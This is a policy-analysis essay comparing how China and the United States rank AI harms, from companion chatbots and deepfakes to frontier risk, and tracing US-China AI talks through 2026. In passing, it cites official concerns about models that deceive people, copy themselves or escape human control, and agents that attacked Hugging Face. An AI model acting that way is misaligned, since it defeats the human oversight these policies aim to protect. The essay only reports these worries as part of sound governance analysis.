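China has binding rules on companion chatbots but only guidance on frontier risk, while California and New York have laws on both. Comparisons of what officials in the two countries write don't support the simplest explanation for such differences, which is that the officials fear different things.

### Similar worries on paper

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues made the most careful comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they gathered 30 documents from China and 14 from the United States, including policies, technical standards and papers from AI companies. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed, and judged how far the two countries agreed.

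The study found at least moderate agreement between American and Chinese documents on every major risk it tracked except privacy. That includes dangerous capabilities, a category that covers help with weapons and escape from human control, although the American documents discussed both of these more often. The countries agreed less about remedies, and agreement was weak on liability and on what companies should disclose.

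The comparison is dated. Much of the American text came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. TC260 has since written about weapons and loss of control at greater length, so the Chinese documents would probably show more concern today. The study also can't show how either country ranks near-term harm, because its eight categories of risk don't include harm to children, sexual deepfakes or emotional dependence, and it leaves out state laws.

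Officials in both countries have noticed that AI could provide dangerous chemical information, but they classify the risk differently. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research academy, tested models for information on hazardous chemicals under "content security", the category that also covers gambling and pornography, so its testers were looking for forbidden text. Biden's order focused on whether AI would give a would-be weapon maker new abilities beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model could pass a test for forbidden text by refusing blunt requests and still fail a test for new abilities.

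*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, professors and company experts. In both countries, some of them feared AI systems that escape control or rapidly improve themselves. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the collection doesn't show how common these fears are.

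China's main addition was a concern with illegal speech. In a 2024 document, TC260 warns companies about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and also tells them to suspend any user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin noted that China had not announced an AI safety institute, a gap that CnAISDA has since partly filled.

Officials in both countries know about the dangers of frontier AI, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain why they turn some worries into binding rules and leave others in guidance.

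### What the public fears

Perhaps each government regulates what its people fear. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are. Among Gen Z, the youngest group of adults, 40% of Americans answered "very serious", but only 13% of Chinese did. The question didn't separate catastrophic dangers, such as an engineered epidemic, from everyday ones, such as losing a job.

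Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which uses a 2026 survey of 32 countries, reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's effect on online disinformation and the job market. Neither worry fits neatly under frontier risk or child protection, the subjects that take up most of the American legislative debate.

Chinese respondents are far more optimistic about AI than Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45% of Americans, consider AI more beneficial than harmful. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and the students ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity's existence. Their main concern about AI was surveillance, which is the concern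 Beijing has least reason to act on.

Chinese people may still accept particular kinds of surveillance. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a study of AI traffic cameras, found that Chinese participants considered the cameras less risky and more acceptable than Americans or Europeans did.

Beijing regulates AI more heavily than Washington at the national level, even though Americans are more afraid of AI, so public fear does not explain the difference. Regulation may be part of the reason the Chinese public is calmer. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep the content safe. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving vehicle crashes, so the public hears less bad news. Asterisk warns that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they fear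 being left behind.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Five other explanations look to politics, law and circumstances. Each makes a prediction that the record could contradict.

| Explanation | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | A state that manages information worries most about what people see | China regulates content first and other harms later |
| Law | Free speech, federalism and lawsuits limit what American officials can do | American rules rely on removal, disclosure and liability, whoever is in power |
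| Position in the race | The country with the strongest models meets their dangers first | The leader acts on frontier risk before the follower |
| Agency in charge | Officials see the problems their agency exists to solve | Priorities change after a different agency takes over |
| Focusing events | A shocking case gives people with a proposal their chance | Rules follow publicised cases and address the harm in them |

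### Political control

The history of China's first AI rules fits the prediction well. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the first of them back to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories when the party wanted to choose them itself. The deepfake rules began with popular face-swapping videos. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer still considered control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules.

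But the same rules contain parts the party had no obvious need for. In 2020 a magazine article, building on research by Chinese sociologists, described how algorithms that set delivery times were putting food couriers in danger. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules included protections for workers. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis", which sounds less sinister than "deepfakes". Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* summarises research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who also find that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape the safeguards on generative AI.

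The companion chatbot measures fit this explanation even less well, because a teenager's attachment to a chatbot doesn't threaten the party. A better precedent is China's strict limits on children's video games, which Singer and Sheehan describe as the model for the new measures. The explanation could be broadened to include the party's wish to shape the young, but then it would fit almost any rule.

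The party's wish for political control also doesn't clearly predict how China would treat frontier risk. A party that wants to stay in control should be especially afraid of a technology that nobody can control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American research group that favours international limits on AI. So far that fear has produced only guidance. The wish to control information explains why China dealt with content first, but not why it has yet to go further on frontier risk.

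### Law

American law clearly affects which tools officials choose. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to act only after a victim complains, and California's SB 243 relies on disclosure and lawsuits. Both fit this explanation, as do the weak agreement about liability in the documents Siddiqui studied and Singer and Sheehan's contrast between China's prescriptive rules and America's reliance on liability.

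Free-speech law is much less helpful in explaining which harm comes first. The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to ordering platforms to delete posts, but probably a smaller one to testing whether a model can help build a weapon. If free-speech law decided the ranking, Congress should have found it easier to pass a law on frontier AI than one on images, but it passed the law on images instead.

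Federalism explains why so many American rules come from the states. A bill that fails in Congress can still pass in California or New York, so the US can have laws on both kinds of harm even when Congress is deadlocked. Chinese regulators face no such deadlock and can issue rules quickly, but that doesn't determine which rules they issue.

Adam's Law is harder to explain this way, because California passed its design rules and time limits under the same constitution that supposedly leads Americans to rely on lawsuits. If the courts uphold it, American law permits more regulation than this explanation assumes.

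### Position in the race

The United States encountered the dangers of frontier models first. Mythos and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all American. Chinese officials have had less direct experience with such models, which may help explain why their rules are still advisory.

But the United States was also ahead in 2025, when its government was reducing oversight. Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, as Axios recounts. The order had required developers of the largest models to share some safety test results with the government. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the White House's action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race and favoured a hands-off policy. The United States has therefore had the strongest models both while increasing oversight and while reducing it.

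Fear of losing a lead can discourage caution. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) compared 16 American policy documents from three presidencies with Chinese national and local plans. Software identified each document's most distinctive words and rated its emotional tone, and the American documents were more emotional. One report by a US national security commission mentioned China 205 times, while the Chinese plans focused on innovation and industry and barely mentioned America.

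That study predates ChatGPT, and it covers plans for developing AI more than rules for restraining it. Beijing has also become more open about the rivalry since then, as TC260's complaint about export controls shows.

The country that leads in AI also faces near-term harms early. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the United States as the frontier market for companion AI and traces the first major lawsuits to that market. If the leading country faces both kinds of harm first, its lead can't explain why it would rank one above the other.

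The race explains more about China. A government trying to catch up has good reason to avoid burdening the companies that train its best models, while a ban on virtual girlfriends for children costs those companies little. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, August 2024) found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to competition. A year later, Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in speeches.

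### The agency in charge

CAICT treated hazardous chemicals as a content problem even though it is tied to the industry ministry, not to the CAC, which regulates content. Its choice is therefore not good evidence that officials focus on the harms their own agency handles. The habit of thinking about AI as a source of forbidden text had evidently spread well beyond the content regulator, which suggests that political control is the underlying reason.

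The CAC has also broadened its originally narrow focus. TC260 wrote its warnings about biological weapons and runaway systems under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the CAC's leading position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, but Geopolitechs found that by the time of the 2025 framework the CAC was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. The CAC may have taken up these wider problems to avoid losing them to another agency. Its binding rules, though, still concern services that reach the public.

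In Washington, the Treasury gained its role in AI security after the danger had been identified. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives when Anthropic previewed Mythos, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The June order then put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Lawfare found no clear reason for choosing the Treasury over the government's cybersecurity agency, except perhaps Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. The Treasury's new role may also affect future priorities, since a finance ministry is likely to pay more attention to risks to banks than to biological risks.

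### Washington between March and June 2026

The clearest test of the explanations comes from a few months in which American policy changed and most of its surroundings did not. Only 18 days separated the White House's legislative framework of 20 March from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April, according to the dates in GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

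By early May, officials were discussing a review of models before release. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations. The order on voluntary testing followed on 2 June. Four days later, according to the Arms Control Association, a memorandum banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens, a kind of restriction Trump had avoided in his earlier directives.

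Mythos can explain why US policy changed between March and June, and officials cited the danger it posed to computer systems. The constitution, the president and the rivalry with China stayed the same over that period, so they can't explain the change, though they may have influenced the form of the new policy. Goldman notes that officials spoke more of immediate threats to national security than of the existential dangers that had concerned Biden's officials.

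This was an imperfect experiment, because some of the people had changed. By May, David Sacks, the adviser most closely identified with the hands-off policy, was no longer the White House's AI "czar", and Bessent had become more influential. The companies also had their own reasons to help, including a wish to avoid harsher measures, sources at leading developers told Axios.

The size of the change is also disputed. CSIS considers the June order light-touch and concludes that those who want faster AI development still dominate. "Light-touch" is a fair description of the order's text, but the conclusion overlooks the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days later. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the result as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Frontier risk rose in the government's ranking, but the evidence for this is mostly in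 enforcement, with very little in law.

Mythos introduced a new ability and became a sensational news story, so the episode supports two explanations. Washington might have acted because American companies had reached a dangerous level of capability first, or because Anthropic's announcement made the danger impossible to ignore.

### Deaths in America, rules in China

The companion chatbot measures make it somewhat easier to tell these two explanations apart. In February 2026 Singer and Sheehan wrote that China had not yet had a case as widely publicised as the American ones. But Chinese policy experts' attention to the Character.AI case led TC260 to include dependence on human-like AI in its 2025 framework, and the CAC's draft came out three months later. The Fudan report also analyses the Raine lawsuit and the laws in New York and California.

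A foreign event apparently helped start a Chinese rule, even though China has neither America's free-speech law nor its tradition of suing companies. Foreign events had played a similar role before. Sheehan describes how Chinese scholars, journalists and companies studied a BuzzFeed News deepfake and New York City's debates on algorithmic transparency while China was working on its first AI rules.

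But Mythos also made news in China, and no binding rule on frontier models has followed. The contrast suggests that a publicised case leads to a rule only where officials are ready to act on it. When the American deaths became known, the CAC already regulated public chatbots, and China had years of experience with limiting children's gaming. A rule on dangerous capabilities would have covered companies' internal research, where the CAC has little authority, and might have slowed developers that Beijing wants to catch up.

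Shocking events have also had uneven effects in the United States. Teenagers' deaths helped produce laws in California but no federal law. The Grok scandal led the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which then stalled in the House. People who explain policy through shocking events tend to remember the ones that led to laws, so the explanation can look stronger than it is.

### Which explanations survive

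No single explanation accounts for the whole record. Focusing events best explain the timing of both the change in Washington and the Chinese rules on companions, but it is hard to predict from this explanation which events will matter. In China, political control explains the early emphasis on content, and the wish to catch up is the most plausible reason for leaving frontier developers alone. Law explains American officials' actions much better than their concerns. The agency in charge seems the weakest of the five explanations, because agencies in both countries took on new dangers after those dangers had become important.

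None of the five explanations accounts for the change in American policy on frontier risk in January 2025, which happened because a new president took office. No new law had passed, no famous incident had occurred, and the United States was still ahead of China. If an election can change the American ranking, the country may not have a settled national ranking to explain. Xi Jinping has led China for as long as it has regulated AI, so nobody can tell how much of its ranking is his own.

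Several developments could separate the remaining explanations:

- A Chinese developer may build a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. If Beijing then imposes binding tests before anything goes wrong, capability matters more than shocking events. If it waits for an attack on a Chinese bank or power grid, events matter more.
- Beijing may finish its planned rules on safety from development to deployment. If the industry ministry runs them and they still begin with forbidden content, the agency in charge matters less than the party's concern with information.
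- American courts may rule on Adam's Law. If they strike down its limits on chatbots, the legal explanation becomes stronger, and other states will probably return to disclosure and lawsuits.
- The new Congress may pass a frontier bill in 2027. If it does so without another serious incident, the party in control will have mattered more than any of the five explanations allows.

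## Whether the two agendas crowd each other out

Prioritizing one kind of harm hurts the victims of the other only if the two agendas compete for something scarce. Supporters of both agendas believe they do, and each group tends to think its own is losing.

### Two complaints about distraction

The older complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that policy should stay focused on not using the technology to hurt people. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in *Big bang, low bar*, objected to "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bender was still making the case in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She argued that AI companies benefit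 from the fear because it makes their products seem powerful and hides the damage they do to workers and the environment.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. It argues that the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the fear of extinction more simply than the critics' view that talk of extinction brought in the hype and investment. Even if the fear did produce hype, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

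AI policy writer Anton Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* makes the reverse complaint. Writing before the 2026 midterms, Leicht argued that voters care about jobs and children, so politicians would regulate those and leave out frontier safety. Supporters could attach a frontier-safety clause to a child-safety bill, but in Leicht's view negotiators would cut it as soon as industry objected, because few voters would miss it.

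Leicht worries in *AI & Child Safety* that narrow fixes such as age limits would use up a rare chance to regulate. Leicht doesn't oppose protecting children, but wants lawmakers to use the public's anger to address the way persuasive AI systems treat users of every age.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best test of the older complaint is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British.

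Participants in three groups read five news headlines each, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic differed between the sets of headlines. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were and how much impact they would have.

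The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Significance is after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

| Judgement | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
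| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The same team ran both studies, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

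The immediate harms that worried people most were bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not apply to concerns about children and chatbots. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. The article focuses on the distraction claim, so Leicht's version still lacks a comparable test.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the finding as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because a participant can give both harms a ten without having to choose between them, while a Senate committee cannot debate two bills in the same hour. Legislators also answer to donors, party leaders and bereaved parents, and the experiment did not include those pressures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals,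 but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### Public attention

Other evidence on public attention counts against the older complaint. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want such pressure, so they had reason to want an accurate answer.

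News coverage leans slightly in the same direction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasize tangible harm to society more than researchers do. Misuse ranked second among the risks in news articles and third in research papers. But the misuse category includes both weapons and deepfakes, so the ranking can't show which agenda gets more coverage.

### Counting documents and laws

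Counts of official documents are a closer measure of how legislators and agencies spend their time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model had sorted the documents by the risks they mention and marked those that set out detailed measures.

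| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Neither agenda dominates the list. Fraud comes first, but weapons and dangerous capabilities are close behind, and loss of control gets as little attention as toxic content. The categories don't fit the present dispute exactly, because none is specifically about children and one document can count under several. The period covered also ends before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

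State laws focus much more on near-term harm. In 2025, states enacted 67 laws on deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, and two on frontier safety, according to its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Chatbots were the subject of only 3.8% of the bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025*, close to the 2.9% on frontier or foundation models. But in 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* finds that chatbot laws far outnumbered those in any other category.

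A lopsided count is not evidence of crowding out, however, because a deepfake law can be a page long and pass without opposition, while a frontier law regulates some of the richest companies in the world. If the agendas displaced each other, states that acted on one should have been less likely to act on the other.

In 2025, the states that passed frontier laws also acted on everyday harm. California and New York passed the year's two frontier laws, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) lists them as the two states that enacted companion chatbot laws that year. Both have large Democratic majorities and may simply regulate technology more than other states do, but they show that a state can pass both kinds of law in the same year. Fourteen states passed companion chatbot or similar laws in 2026, which gives researchers a better sample for checking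 whether those states now neglect frontier risk.

### Time and bargaining power in Congress

Congress has less room on its calendar than a state legislature that wants to act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, saw little time for an AI bill in mid-2026. The clearest case of child safety taking time from frontier risk came that summer, when the Senate Commerce Committee put off broader AI legislation until after its recess to take up children's bills first (Legis1, 2026).

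The delay seems to have been short. By 10 September, people close to the Senate talks were describing them to reporters, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of both parties were proposing rules after the summer's cyber incidents. Leicht had predicted that warning shots would not give frontier safety enough political weight. The incidents gave it more than Leicht expected, though not enough to pass a law by early December.

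Earlier hearings don't show catastrophic risk crowding out everyday harm either. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied six Senate Judiciary hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, when warnings of extinction were prominent. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, while the others dealt with general rules or the views of industry insiders. None focused mainly on children, but that is weak evidence that catastrophic risk drew attention away from them, because other hearings may have covered the subject.

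The two agendas compete more directly over bargaining power. The White House wants preemption of state AI laws, and supporters of both agendas have tried to get something in return for it. In June, Axios reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating to trade preemption of some state AI laws for White House support for KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI copies of people's voices and faces. Leicht had proposed trading preemption for frontier AI rules, as the FRONTIER Act would do. If one side traded away broad preemption, the other would have much less to offer the White House.

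Congress could split preemption, overriding state frontier laws in one bill and some other state AI laws in another, so supporters of each agenda could get some of what they want. Disagreement over how much state law to override has held up both sets of bills, which is a separate problem from a shortage of time. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, considers preemption central to the fight over the House's child-safety package too.

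### Staff and technical skill

Evidence on the third scarce resource, officials who understand AI, is thin. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) note that state policymakers often lack technical expertise, which is one reason 31 states have set up AI committees. They read the 18 reports those committees had published. Eight (44%) covered fraud and manipulation, about one in six covered cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none covered AI pursuing its own goals. So the states' limited expertise has gone mostly to near-term harm, although this doesn't prove the committees would otherwise have studied loss of control.

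In Washington, the two kinds of work need different people. An FTC lawyer who handles complaints about fake nudes could not replace a CAISI scientist who tests models for cyberattacks, so giving the lawyer more cases takes little from the scientist's work. But the two kinds of work do compete for budgets and senior officials' attention. The FTC chairman, for instance, also helps lead the task force that oversees frontier safety.

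The two agendas are more likely to compete in Beijing, where the CAC and TC260 deal with both kinds of harm. TC260 put its labelling standards ahead of any on weapons or loss of control, though perhaps only because rules for labels are easier to write. Neither government appears to publish figures on how its staff divide their time.

### Tools that could serve both

Some people in both camps think the agendas help each other. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that concern for children has made safety part of a conversation that used to be about beating China. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies, with risks to children handled under the same rules.

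Outside testing is the most promising tool the two agendas share. An independent tester with access to a new model before release could check whether it helps a novice grow a pathogen and whether it encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts during a long conversation. The tests require different experts, but both depend on access to the model, independence from the developer and the freedom to report bad results. A law that secured these three things for one kind of test would make the other much easier to carry out.

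Actual laws overlap less than this. Adam's Law requires audits of companion chatbots, and the Illinois frontier law requires third-party audits from 2028. A large developer with its own companion chatbot could fall under both kinds of law, but a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model would fall under only the chatbot law. So although testing serves both agendas, one audit requirement can't replace the other.

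Age checks serve only the everyday-harm agenda. They let a company identify a 13-year-old user and switch off romantic role-play, but they don't stop an adult who wants help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes its developer's control. If a legislature puts its effort into age checks, that work does nothing to reduce frontier risk, which is the outcome Leicht fears.

Whether other tools serve both agendas depends on their wording. Whistleblower protection can easily serve both, since an employee who reports that a chatbot flirts with children needs the same protection from dismissal as one who reports a hidden weapons test. Incident reporting could also cover both kinds of harm, but California's single-incident threshold would leave out a series of suicides. Duties of care vary in the harms they cover. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) calls for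 one against foreseeable harm to minors, whereas the Senate's frontier draft would create one against catastrophe.

Joining the agendas in one bill also has a political drawback. HB 286, from a Republican-led state, combined child safety with duties for frontier developers, and Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile account, dismisses the child-safety part as "window dressing". Leicht doubted that groups like Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies would fight for binding frontier standards, but both signed the September letter asking the Senate for them. Signing a letter requires little of them, so the real test will come if they have to risk a children's bill to keep a frontier clause in it.

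### Lee's pyramid

In ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pictures AI governance as a pyramid. Frontier risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons are at the tip, and rules on data, copyright, liability and platforms are in the middle. The broad base is AI's effect on society, including jobs, inequality, mental health and human relationships. Much of the US-China dialogue on AI safety concentrates on the tip. Lee finds this understandable, but thinks that the base may matter most in the long run and that there has been far less experimentation with rules for it.

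Lee's picture fits jobs better than children. Mental health and relationships belong to its base, yet China's companion chatbot measures and more than a dozen American state laws address them. Lee seems right about employment, since only seven of the 684 federal documents set out detailed measures on inequality and worse jobs. The frontier and child-safety agendas may both be crowding out these economic concerns, which have fewer organised supporters in Washington than either agenda.

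Lee's examples come from Chinese courts and arbitrators. In Hangzhou, a company decided that AI could do much of a quality-control supervisor's work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to compensate him. An arbitration commission in Beijing rejected a similar defence because the employer had chosen to adopt AI.

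These cases also suggest why diplomats can focus on catastrophic risk without setting back work on everyday harm. The Hangzhou court could protect the supervisor without US help, but neither government alone can stop a terrorist from using a model built in the other country.

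## Whether different priorities block international coordination

AI harms can cross borders, so the United States and China have a reason to coordinate even if their domestic rules never match. Skeptics argue that a shared rule would require both governments to agree on which harm to prevent, define it, and spend money and political capital on enforcement at home. They say a government that ranks the harm low has little reason to make that effort for a rival.

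Countries with different priorities may sign a vague agreement. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the May 2026 summit and finds that both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may do little harm in a statement about friendship, but it could be dangerous in an agreement about when to warn each other of an attack.

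The opposite view is that two countries need only a few shared dangers to cooperate, and their domestic priorities hardly matter. Washington and Moscow kept up crisis contacts during the Cold War while disagreeing about almost everything else. More recently, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China has agreed to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, a drug that kills far more Americans than Chinese. China probably agreed partly to improve trade relations. If so, a government can act against a harm it doesn't rank highly when it gets something in return.

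### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. The envoys discussed risks and how to manage them but announced no agreement. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, report that the Americans complained of misuse of AI, including by China, without explaining what they meant, and that the Chinese took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Each government's main public complaint was about the other's behaviour, and neither accused the other of prioritising the wrong harms.

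In Lima, Peru, that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two presidents had agreed on a specific limit for AI. Neither probably had to give anything up, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement did not cover uses of AI that lead up to the decision, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, and it included no way for either country to check the other's compliance.

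### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not name the subjects, the officials in charge or a date.

By July, officials were planning a meeting for September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the talks were expected to cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race. Asia Times (2026) also expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda.

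Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, held the meeting in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the AI talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Trade and finance officials therefore ran the dialogue. A finance minister is unlikely to raise a harm such as nudify apps, so the choice of officials may have influenced the agenda as much as any national ranking of harms did.

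Days later, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to establish the dialogue formally and to create the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and the channel is for "incidents". Neither text defines an incident or includes the national-security threshold that Bessent had mentioned.

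The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said the two leaders had agreed on, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese text calls it "AI". The difference is mostly harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But an official deciding whether something is a "super intelligence incident" could easily take the words literally and ignore a malfunction in an ordinary model.

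At the summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If an AI system damaged a military network, officials might have to choose between the military channel and the AI channel, and the governments have not explained how the two would work together.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss as well as AI. Afterwards the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

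Bessent gave the most specific account of the understanding in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

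Trump went further, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but mentions neither military AI nor joint rules. A longer Chinese-language version on the CAC's website adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but does not mention a military understanding either.

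Bessent's account is plausible because it extends the Lima statement and fits what Xi said about human control. But the understanding rests on one government's description of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The round of talks due in November apparently did not take place as a separate meeting. The US and Chinese leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, but by early December neither government seems to have announced that the round had been held.

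On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption in legal scholar Gilad Abiri's commentary on the Caixin website still described the next dialogue as planned for that month.

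Officials may have met privately, or the governments may decide to count the Shenzhen conversations as the promised exchange. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much, particularly as Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The lack of an announcement matters more for the incident channel, because the dialogue is the obvious place to settle the channel's details.

| Meeting | Participants | Agreed | Left undefined |
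|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Envoys of Biden and Xi | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Any next step |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Checks, and other uses of AI in nuclear command |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To hold government talks on AI | Subjects, officials and dates |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | What to report, to whom, and what happens next |
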